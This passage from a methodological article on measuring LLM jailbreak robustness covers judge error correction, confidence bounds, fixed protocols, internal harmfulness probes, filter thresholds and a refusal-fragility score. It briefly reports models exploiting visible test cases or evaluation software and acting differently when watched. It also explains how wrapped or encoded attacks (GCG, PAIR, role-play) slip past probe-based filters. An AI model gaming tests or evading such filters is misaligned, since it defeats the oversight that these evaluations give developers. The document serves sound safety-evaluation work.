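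Even with a fixed judge, the tester has to decide how to score unclear answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models, scoring each answer 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous or irrelevant. On this scale, a model that refuses half the prompts and complies with the rest averages 0.5, and so does a model that always writes gibberish. If ambiguous and irrelevant answers count as safe instead, the gibberish model rises to 1 and the other stays at 0.5. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable scoring choices like these substantially changed the ranking of the 26 models. Publishing the number of answers in each category lets readers apply their own rule.

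### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction, it is possible to correct the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a test with one response per goal. Let a be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Harmful responses that the judge flags make up TPR·a of the total, and harmless ones that it flags make up FPR·(1 − a). The ASR counts both, so on average

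ASR = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a).

In one example, two systems both give harmful responses half the time (a = 0.5), and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The ASR is nevertheless 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. The whole difference comes from the judge, but a reader would conclude from it that B is less safe.

These figures determine the error rates. When half the responses are harmful, the ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, so their sum is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. Accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means TPR − FPR = 0.6 for both systems. Solving for each system gives the values in the table.

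To recover the true rate, subtract FPR from both sides of the formula, which leaves ASR − FPR = (TPR − FPR)·a, and then divide:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| ASR | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Corrected rate | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 |

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. It assumes the judge does better than guessing, with a TPR above its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close. If they differ by only 0.1, a 1-point error in the ASR becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

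Reusing one set of error rates for several models is valid only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. If a tester applied system B's rates to system A, the corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.46. Judges' error rates do differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the judges' ASRs varied by up to 24% across four models derived from Mistral 7B.

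*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a set of human-labelled responses and publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval. A small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it contains 20 harmful responses and the judge flags 15 of them, the estimated TPR is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. With a measured ASR of 10% and an FPR of 2%, the true rate could be from 9% to 16%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the ASR and the FPR.

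People also need to label responses that the judge didn't flag. Checking only the flagged ones removes the judge's false positives but can't find the harmful responses it missed. Suppose the judge flags 10% of responses and 90% of those are harmful, while 5% of the unflagged responses are harmful. The true rate is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%, and the judge missed a third of the harmful responses.

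### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from some distribution, sends each one to the model once, and none of them works. The true success rate p may still be above zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

If a run of n independent draws produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is approximately 3/n. If the true rate were above that bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

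If p = 1%, an attacker who makes 300 fresh, independent draws from the same distribution has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true for any number of draws, as long as the attacker makes as many as the tester did, because the bound is defined as the rate at which that many draws would produce at least one success 95% of the time. To show that an attacker is unlikely to succeed in 300 attempts, the tester needs far more than 300 draws.

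| Draws in the test, all failures | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that 300 draws succeed at least once, if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9% |

The attacker in the last column doesn't read the replies or adapt to them, and he accepts success on any goal. For an attacker with one particular goal, the chance of success depends on how the failures are spread across goals.

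The bound covers only the distribution the attacks came from, so it doesn't apply to a new attack method. Published prompt collections are rarely random samples, so even the 1% refers to an imagined population of similar prompts.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the tester wrote 30 prompts and sampled ten responses to each, for 300 responses in total. If success depends mainly on the prompt, the test is closer to 30 draws than 300, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

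A judge that misses harmful responses weakens the bound further. Zero flags in 300 responses means the rate of *flagged* responses is probably below 1%. The judge flags at least TPR·a of all responses, so the true rate a could be as high as 1% divided by TPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges for AI agents that handle transactions, and its judge caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. With a TPR of 0.2, the upper bound would be 5%. If nobody has compared the judge with human labels, its TPR is unknown, and a result of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

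### What fixed protocols do well

Fixed protocols are the best way to find out whether something has changed. The result of an adaptive test depends partly on the attacker's skill and patience. If one red team breaks model A in two hours and another needs a week to break model B, the difference may come from the teams. A fixed protocol runs the same attempts on both models, and another laboratory can repeat it.

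A fixed protocol also lets the tester compare models prompt by prompt, which reveals smaller differences than comparing two totals. Suppose an attack set succeeds on 20 of 300 prompts before an update and on 30 of 300 after it. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Now suppose the prompts were the same, and the update added ten successes and removed none. If changes were equally likely in both directions, all ten would go the same way only about 0.2% of the time. The developer can then read those ten responses to see what went wrong. Running the old model twice also helps, because Larsen's results show that some verdicts change without an update.

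The same pairing can isolate a cause. Kadadekar's rerun of 55 cases kept the prompts, weights and hardware the same and changed only the batch setting, so the setting is a convincing explanation for the flips. If an attacker had revised the prompts between the two runs, we could not have attributed the flips to the batch setting.

Fixed protocols also take little work to run once the prompts exist, since each prompt needs only a response and a verdict, so a developer can run one after every update. Beyer and colleagues criticize small datasets but accept that they speed up research, and that even 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate an attack when its effect is large.

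A fixed protocol may be enough to measure a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Someone who asks how to stab a balloon isn't trying to defeat the model, so a fixed list of harmless requests is a reasonable way to measure how often it refuses them. Beyer and colleagues want developers of defences to report this refusal rate alongside the ASR, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look like a perfect defence.

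A fixed protocol can prove that a failure exists, since one harmful response that a person has checked is enough. One failure does not refute a claim that failures are rare, because even if the true rate were 0.5%, a run of 300 draws would contain at least one failure 78% of the time. For a failure to count against a safety claim, the threat model must also allow the attack that produced it. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of GCG sometimes produce attacks containing special control tokens that a user couldn't send. Success with such an attack is not evidence against a claim about ordinary chat users.

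Passing a fixed test rules out large weaknesses to the kinds of attack in the test, which is useful to know if the model failed the same test last month, but it can't establish that the model is robust.

### Reuse, contamination and models that recognise tests

A fixed test becomes less informative as developers use it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, tests them all on the same 300 prompts and keeps the version with the lowest ASR. If every version has a true rate of 10% and they fail on unrelated prompts, the version the team keeps will score about 7% on average. This happens even if nobody trains on the test, because the team has selected the version with the luckiest result. On new prompts, that version would average 10%. Teams therefore need a second set of prompts that they don't use until development is over.

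Contamination means that the test material, or something very close to it, was in the training data. In a safety test this can happen on purpose, when a developer trains the model to refuse published jailbreaks. The model becomes safer against those jailbreaks, but its score no longer shows how well it resists unfamiliar ones. Training against an attack method can have a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defence trained against GCG. It is also fairly resistant to other attacks that try to force the same opening words from the model, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those words.

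One remedy is to keep changing the prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that exposure to a benchmark can make a model appear to generalise better than it does, unless the test is protected, updated or redesigned. It also cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had largely stopped separating the top models. But changing the prompts gives up the comparability that makes a fixed protocol valuable. A tester can keep the old set for continuity and also run both the old and the new model on a fresh set. If the new model improves far more on the old prompts than on fresh ones of similar difficulty, contamination or repeated selection is a likely reason.

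If a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, the measured rate won't apply to real use, even with fresh prompts, a perfect judge and a large sample. Many safety prompts are easy to recognise. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in popular datasets as repetitive and blunt, and most are a single short message in English.

There is still little evidence on how often models act on such cues. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on cases in which leading models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software without completing the intended task. They treat these cases as examples from particular set-ups, not as an estimate of how common the behaviour is. They also point to experiments that compare how a model behaves when told it is being monitored and when told it isn't.

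A tester can make a similar comparison in a fixed protocol by sending each request twice, once in the usual test format and once in the form it would take in the product, with the same settings and judge. A clear difference in the failure rate shows that the format matters, although the cause may be something other than the model recognizing the test, as with Gringras's answer options. Even without a difference, the model may still have noticed a cue that the tester left in both versions.

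## Checking an internal score against what the model does

A fixed protocol can't give a result until the model has written its answers and a judge has labelled them. An internal score needs neither step, so a developer could compute one after every training run or use it to block a prompt before the model replies. The score is useful as a safety metric only if it predicts what the model would write, and checking that requires answers the model has actually written.

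### Why developers want scores without answers

The main reason is the cost of automated red-teaming, in which one model writes the attacks, the model under test replies and a third model judges the replies, often over several turns. *Evaluation without Generation*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, gives two further reasons. Testers can't lawfully generate some kinds of output, such as child sexual abuse material, and red-teaming doesn't scale to auditing a whole platform of user-uploaded models.

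Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, propose a score for a whole model that requires no generated text. They compute it in four steps:

1. They feed the model recorded conversations of four kinds: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, harmful questions without any disguise, and copies of the jailbreaks in which a fixed refusal replaces the assistant's replies. At each point where the assistant would speak next, they record the activations at the last token, averaged within the lower, middle and upper layers. Each conversation becomes a path through the space of activations.
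2. They fit a low-dimensional subspace to the activations from ordinary conversations.
3. At each step of a path, they measure the angle between the direction in which the activations move and the direction that leads straight away from this subspace. A small angle means that the conversation is moving away from ordinary behaviour.
4. They compare how the angles are distributed in two kinds of conversation at the same stage, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Adding up the stages and averaging over the layer groups gives the Jensen–Shannon separability (JSS).

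The final score combines two ratios with equal weight:

score = ½ · JSS(jailbreak, ordinary) / JSS(undisguised, ordinary) + ½ · min JSS(jailbreak, refusal) / max JSS(jailbreak, refusal),

where the minimum and maximum are over the stages of the conversation. The first ratio is high when jailbreaks stand out from ordinary conversation almost as clearly as undisguised harmful questions do. The second is high when the difference between a jailbreak and a refusal lasts to the end.

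Lin and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of models with a ranking from 21 red-teaming protocols, which had more than 7,000 test cases. Their abstract mentions over 40 models, and their appendix lists results for 36. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. According to the paper's first version, τ was close to perfect within selected groups of models and fell slightly as the pool grew, but the values appear only in a plot. The appendix also contains a large exception. The score ranks Llama-3-8B-Instruct last of the 36 models, at about 0.16, but the model was the third most resistant on average in red-teaming.

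By Lin and colleagues' count, the method uses less than 1% of the resources that red-teaming does. The token figure is this low partly because they counted each pass through the model as a single token, however long the conversation. They also left out the time needed to compute JSS and build the ordinary reference set, which they considered small. The method would probably still use far fewer resources under a stricter count, because generating text is slow, but it needs a stock of recorded attacks.

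They also tracked JSS while fine-tuning a model towards safe or harmful answers, and describe it as an early warning of declining safety. In the runs towards safe answers, JSS for jailbreaks against refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of cases. It changed before the rate of unsafe answers in only 45% of cases, and after it in 48%. The refusal rate counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so JSS gave a clearer early warning for the wording of refusals than for harmful output.

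Tests that attack the model but require little compute are an alternative. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* reports a rank correlation of up to 0.97 between the results of such tests and those of a simulated group of attackers. This correlation requires its own tests, and because it compares whole models, it can't be used to decide which prompts a filter should block. A filter needs a score that ranks individual prompts correctly.

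### Intent, wrapping and success

Luo and colleagues separate three facts about a prompt that people often treat as one:

- Harmful intent, H, is 1 if the underlying request is harmful.
- Wrapping, W, is 1 if a jailbreak wrapper surrounds the request.
- Success, Y, is 1 if a particular model actually gives a harmful answer, according to a particular judge.

H and W depend only on the text. Y also depends on the model, the decoding settings and the judge, so the same prompt can have different Y values on different models. A failed jailbreak has H = 1, W = 1 and Y = 0.

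Three claims about a score each need a different kind of evidence. Construct validity here requires the score to rank harmful requests above benign ones. Outcome validity means it ranks prompts that succeed on a specific model above those that fail. Decision validity means a threshold on the score keeps working as intended, for instance by still blocking about 5% of benign prompts after users start writing differently.

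Published evidence is often about the first claim. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, a detector that uses a model's internal states. It outperforms open guard models at detecting harmful content, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. A detection test doesn't show that prompts with low scores are unlikely to produce harmful answers, though a filter's operator might conclude that from the result.

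### The same goals, with and without wrappers

To test that conclusion, Luo and colleagues took 100 benign and 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench and wrote each one both as a plain request and inside a wrapper, making 400 prompts. They used five families of wrapper, such as role-play and claims of authority, and applied each family to 20 benign and 20 harmful goals. Both groups got the same wrappers, so the presence of a wrapper can't explain a difference in score between them. Comparing the two versions of each goal also shows how the score changes when the goal stays the same.

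Their score had good construct validity to begin with. They trained it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, and froze it before the audit. On held-out BeaverTails prompts, the score separated harmful from safe with an AUROC of 0.985. They then generated answers to the audit prompts without the probe in place, so the measurement couldn't affect the answers.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

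| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals that got a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for harmful against benign goals | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed harmful prompts | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the prompts more dangerous and made them look safer to the score. The average scores show where the change came from. Write m(H, W) for the average score of a group of prompts. Luo and colleagues report an average wrapper effect of −0.094, which is half the sum of two changes:

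- the change for benign goals, m(0, 1) − m(0, 0);
- the change for harmful goals, m(1, 1) − m(1, 0).

They also report an interaction of −0.257, which is the change for harmful goals minus the change for benign goals. Solving the two equations shows that the average score fell by about 0.22 for harmful goals and rose by about 0.03 for benign ones. The gap between the two averages shrank from 0.65 to 0.39.

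The ranking by success is a separate and worse problem. The AUROC is 0.220, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.109 to 0.343, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversed ranking. The wrappers didn't create the reversal, because it also appears among the plain prompts, although only five of those succeeded.

A natural explanation is that the model refuses the requests it represents as most harmful. If so, successful attacks will tend to be the ones it represents as less harmful, and a good measure of apparent harm will rank them low. Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that wrapping weakens the features behind the score and separately changes the processes that determine whether the model complies. Their audit can't establish which causal explanation is right.

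### What a filter would do with this score

Luo and colleagues tested a filter that blocks every prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on benign prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and measured 5.7% on a separate set of benign prompts. On the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. A filter with a lower threshold, set for a 10% false-positive rate and measured at 11.1%, blocked 59 of the failures and 8 of the successes.

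| | Successful attacks let through | Failed attacks let through | Total let through | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27 | 73 | 100 | 27% |
| Nominal 5% | 23 | 42 | 65 | 35% |
| Nominal 10% | 19 | 14 | 33 | 58% |

The filter reduces the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23 and then to 19. The share of admitted prompts that succeed rises because the filter removes a larger share of the failed attacks than of the successful ones. Luo and colleagues warn against concluding from this rise that the filter is worse than no filter. A filter that blocked 5.7% of all prompts at random would stop about 1.5 of the 27 successful attacks. The score-based filter stops 4, about 2.6 times as many, while blocking the same share of benign prompts.

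The rise from 27% to 35% also applies only to a group in which every prompt is harmful. When Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation with one wrapped benign prompt for each harmful one, the share of admitted prompts that got harmful answers exceeded the share under random blocking by 0.7 percentage points, down from 8.4. In ordinary traffic, where most prompts are benign, the filter would have little effect on how dangerous the average admitted prompt is. Passing the filter is still no reason to think a harmful request is less likely to succeed.

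Luo and colleagues attribute only 24% of the successful attacks that the filter missed at the 5% setting, or about five attacks, to the reversed ranking. They estimate that the filter would have missed 53% even without a wrapper, and they attribute the other 23% to the general effect of wrapping on scores. At the 10% setting, the reversal accounts for 53%. A more sensitive detector would therefore help at the 5% setting, but it would leave about half the problem at the 10% setting.

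### Controls for a score on individual prompts

An AUROC of 0.220 can have causes unrelated to the difference between intent and success. For example, the internal features might contain no usable information about success, in which case any score built from them would fail. Luo and colleagues tested this with a positive control, a new classifier trained on the same features but with success as the label. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful prompts. They kept all prompts with the same goal in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier couldn't do well by remembering goals. If this classifier had blocked 35 prompts, as the filter did, about 6% of the admitted prompts would have succeeded, compared with 35% for the filter.

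A flexible classifier with hundreds of features and only 27 successes may find patterns in noise. Shuffling the success labels and repeating the whole procedure shows how well it does when there is nothing to find. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC was 0.497, close to chance, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the 0.930.

The classifier might still have learned only which wrappers work. When Luo and colleagues left one wrapper family out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.875. They also built a baseline that used the success rate of each family, and it scored 0.156 lower than the classifier on wrapped prompts. Both results suggest that the features contain information about individual goals as well as wrappers.

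But all five families are short fixed templates, and transfer between attacks that differ more is much harder. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes (small classifiers on a model's internal states) on nine successful attack methods and tested them on a tenth. Accuracy on the unseen method averaged under 70% in most cases and often fell below random guessing. The positive control shows that information about success is present before the model answers, but it doesn't provide a detector that someone could deploy against new attacks.

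Comparison with a simple text baseline can show whether access to a model's internals adds anything. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of more natural attacks, Luo and colleagues' outcome-trained classifier reached 0.725 and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.651. Their first draft reported a larger advantage because they had tuned their own method but not the baselines. After they gave both the same tuning, the estimated advantage from internal access was fairly small, at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.139.

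Simple baselines can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts in formats such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, the internal score separated them from plain benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A measure of how evenly each prompt uses its characters, which ignores meaning, separated the two groups almost perfectly. When the researchers encoded both groups, the internal score's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which showed that the first test had measured whether the text was encoded. Testers who transform the harmful prompts should transform the benign ones in the same way.

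Several controls concern the reversal itself:

- **The probe.** A version of the score that inserts no probe gave an outcome AUROC of 0.149, so the insertion didn't cause the reversal. Three other internal measurements gave values between 0.145 and 0.248.
- **Wrapper families.** Some families may have both low scores and high success, which would produce a reversal without any pattern inside a family. Comparing prompts only with the average of their own family raised the AUROC to 0.333, still clearly below 0.5. Part of the 0.220 therefore comes from differences between families.
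- **Chance in the answers.** Luo and colleagues sampled five more answers to each prompt. Depending on how they combined the verdicts, the AUROC was between 0.202 and 0.252.

For comparison, Llama Guard 3, used on the prompt alone, separated wrapped harmful goals from wrapped benign ones with an AUROC of 0.840, but its outcome AUROC was 0.507, close to chance. A score that detects harmful intent well therefore doesn't have to rank successes in reverse, and may not predict success at all.

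Erez and colleagues found that changing the judge alone can change the result, so the choice of judge needs its own control. Luo and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-14B, relabel the same answers, and it labeled only 14 as successes, all of them among Llama Guard's 27. The harmfulness score's outcome AUROC stayed at 0.220, so the reversal doesn't depend on which of these judges is right. The positive control fell to 0.883, and there was no longer evidence that it had learned more than the success rates of the wrapper families. The claim about individual goals therefore depends on Llama Guard's labels, which no human checked blind.

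They tried a third judge, which applied a published scoring rubric, but excluded it because it marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks. Testing a judge on some plain refusals and some helpful answers to benign questions is an easy check before using its labels.

### How far the reversal extends

The results differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 68 of the plain harmful requests and 70 of the wrapped ones, so wrapping made little difference to the total. Llama's score had an outcome AUROC of 0.491 on Mistral's answers, about the same as guessing. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers it was 0.163, but that figure is based on only ten successes. Luo and colleagues also computed separate scores from Llama, Mistral and Qwen and tested each against all three models' answers. The confidence interval was entirely below 0.5 in six of the nine combinations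 and entirely above 0.5 in none.

They then tested seven stronger attacks on Llama, including GCG and PAIR. Judging each attack with two judges gave 14 outcome AUROCs, of which six were clearly below 0.5 and none clearly above. Under Llama Guard, for example, the AUROC was 0.48 for PAIR and 0.19 for GCG. So the score never reliably ranked successful attacks above failed ones. It was sometimes uninformative and sometimes tended to rank the failures higher.

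These 23 results all draw on the same 200 goals. Luo and colleagues calculate that the results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, so they do not report a test that counts how many fall below 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.313 (0.212 to 0.422), with an interval that allows for the shared goals.

Their software also had an error. When it resumed an interrupted run, it checked how many results it had already saved, but not which prompts they belonged to. After a short pilot, it attached some saved answers and scores to the wrong goals, affecting five of the seven attacks on Llama. They found the error because the same goal had different scores in different files, although the scoring had no random element. Fixing it didn't change their conclusions. Storing an identifier with each answer and score prevents the problem.

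### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a working threshold. If a developer halves every score, the AUROC stays the same, but a filter that blocks above 0.5 now blocks nothing. Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of prompts that score 0.8 are harmful.

Luo and colleagues tested ranking, calibration and threshold transfer on new kinds of prompt, this time for predicting harmful intent. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score, read as a probability, and the actual share of harmful prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, and a perfect F1 is 1.

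| Prompts | AUROC | ECE | ECE after recalibration | F1 at the original threshold | F1 after moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

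On WildJailbreak, the ranking was still fairly good, but the score was badly wrong as a probability and the original threshold performed poorly. Moving the threshold recovered some of the loss. Luo and colleagues also recalibrated the scores, converting them with a fixed curve fitted on BeaverTails. This helped on most of the new prompts but made the scores worse on the round-trip translations, even though the ranking there was almost perfect. No such curve can help with encoded prompts, because it keeps the order of the scores, which for those prompts is no better than chance.

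Part of the loss in F1 arises because F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which differs between the datasets. When Luo and colleagues gave harmful and benign prompts equal weight, the threshold that worked best on BeaverTails gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. An operator who moves a filter to a new product therefore needs to know how often harmful prompts occur there.

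A threshold set only on benign prompts, as in the filter example, can also fit new data poorly. The threshold was meant to block 1% of benign prompts, and it blocked 1.2% in the original data. On WildJailbreak it blocked only 0.2% of benign prompts and caught 3% of the harmful ones, whereas a threshold fitted to that data would have caught 25%. An operator who doesn't also measure how many harmful prompts get through may mistake the lower false-positive rate for an improvement.

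*BASIS* (2026) studies prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). It uses one probe to detect whether an attack is present and another to detect whether it has succeeded. Its tests of the first probe also show why AUROC alone isn't enough. AUROC was perfect whether the probe was trained on one of six attack types or on all six, but training on all six gave the best-calibrated confidence. None of the six attack types adapts to the defence.

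### The audit is also a fixed protocol

Luo and colleagues fixed the prompts, wrappers, success criteria and decoding settings before running the matched test. Some of the stronger attacks searched for weaknesses in the model's refusals, but no attacker saw the internal score or tried to lower it.

This doesn't weaken their main negative finding. They found a clear case in which a score detects harmful intent but misses attacks that succeed, and one such case is enough to show that the first ability doesn't guarantee the second. An adaptive attacker could only add to the failures, so the 23 harmful goals that still succeeded with the filter in place are roughly a minimum.

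Positive findings from the same audit don't carry over in this way. The outcome-trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.930 against attackers who had no reason to disguise the features it uses. If a developer used it as a filter, attackers would have a reason to disguise those features, and its ranking could become much worse. The result holds for the wrappers, model version and judge in the test, so a developer who changes any of them needs to generate new answers and check the score again.

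## Testing a correlation across models before relying on it

A developer can test a score that rates individual prompts by sending hundreds of prompts to a single model. A score that rates a whole model gives only one data point per model, so checking whether it predicts safety takes many models, and researchers often have only a handful. With so few, the score can correlate with safety by luck, or because both depend on something else, such as how capable the models are.

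Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can train it further, and earlier studies found that even a few harmless training examples can remove its refusals. A model can therefore pass a refusal test at release and comply with harmful requests soon afterwards. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Geometric Fragility Score (GFS), which is designed to identify fragile models from their activations before anyone retrains them.

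### How the Geometric Fragility Score works

They give 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions to the aligned model and to its base model, the version from before it learned to act as an assistant. At every layer they record the activations at the last token. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. At each layer ℓ, they find a direction v_ℓ along which the aligned model's activations vary a lot and the base model's vary little. The method, contrastive principal component analysis, picks the direction with the largest value of (variance in the aligned model) − 100 × (variance in the base model).
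2. They measure how well this direction separates harmful requests from benign ones. Cohen's d, written d_ℓ, is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.
3. They compare v_ℓ with r_ℓ, a refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. It runs from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, and removing it can stop a model from refusing. The cosine of the angle between v_ℓ and r_ℓ is 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line, and 0 if they are at right angles.
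4. They give each layer a weight w_ℓ proportional to its depth, so the last of 32 layers counts twice as much as the sixteenth, and add up the layers:

GFS = sum over all layers of w_ℓ · |d_ℓ| · (1 − |cos(v_ℓ, r_ℓ)|).

The score is high when the model separates harmful from benign requests strongly, in late layers, and along directions other than the known refusal direction. A high score is supposed to mean that the model's refusals are fragile.

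Of the eight values tried for the first step, 100 best separated harmful from benign prompts in held-out data. Choosing it this way is good practice because the choice didn't depend on the fine-tuning results that the score was later meant to predict.

The last factor in the formula matters most for the main result. Averaged over layers, the cosine is 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which makes the factor about 0.67 and 0.74 respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation rather than a proof, that refusal close to the known direction may be harder for a small update to erase. The opposite is also plausible, since refusal that depends on one known direction gives an attacker a single target. Determining which is right requires testing how the models behave.

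### The fine-tuning test

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on 5 to 200 harmless instructions using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They then sent each model 50 harmful requests and measured how often it complied. Two of the models had complied with 30% and 84% of the requests before fine-tuning, so the relevant comparison is among the five that started out safe.

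| Compliance with harmful requests | Before | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50, 100 and 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma has the lowest GFS of the five models and was the only one below full compliance after 200 examples. Its compliance averaged 68% over three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%. Repeated runs of Qwen-2.5-7B all reached 100%, so the difference between these two models isn't due to a single unusual run.

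Gemma complied with every request after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 harmless examples, but not after training on 200. It is unclear why 200 examples should do less damage than 10.

Lee and colleagues write that GFS is meant to flag fragile refusal, not to forecast every attack. They say its forecasting power needs testing on larger sets of new models, and that the link with fine-tuning applies to the initially safe models they tested. They also acknowledge that they used only English prompts and open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In their abstract, they make a stronger claim, presenting GFS as a practical diagnostic for use before deployment.

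### How much five models can show

If GFS were unrelated to fine-tuning, the one model of the five that resisted fine-tuning would still have a 1 in 5 chance of having the lowest score. Researchers usually want a result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. If only one model resists, meeting that threshold takes more than 20 models.

The other four models add little because they all ended at 100% compliance, which leaves no order for a score to predict. A test is much more informative when every model has a different outcome. The chance of ranking four models perfectly by luck is then 1 in 24, and for five models it is 1 in 120. A better outcome to measure might be the number of training examples at which a model complies with half the requests. After five examples, compliance rates already ranged from 0% to 80%.

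Three of the five models are versions of Qwen 2.5, with the same developer and similar training, so they probably respond to fine-tuning in similar ways. If all three respond alike, the test in effect compares only three families, and the probability of a match by chance is 1 in 3. In a larger study, a tester can allow for this by resampling whole families when calculating confidence intervals, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does for 53 models from 31 families.

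Shared origins also make another pattern in the GFS results harder to interpret. Among sixteen models, the four trained only with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, have the four highest scores. If the sixteen models were independent, this would happen by chance 1 time in 1,820. But any models that share a base aren't independent. The pattern also links GFS to a training method, not to the loss of refusals. Lee and colleagues offer this link as a hypothesis.

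A tester should recalculate the result without each model in turn. Without Gemma, every remaining model ends at 100%, so there is no difference in outcome to predict. The result therefore depends on one model, and anything that distinguishes Gemma from the other four predicts the outcome as well as GFS does. For example, Gemma is the only one from Google, and its layers alternate between attending to nearby text and attending to the whole text.

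A high correlation across only a few models can be compatible with a wide range of true correlations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for an observed correlation of 0.8, using Fisher's standard approximation.

| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

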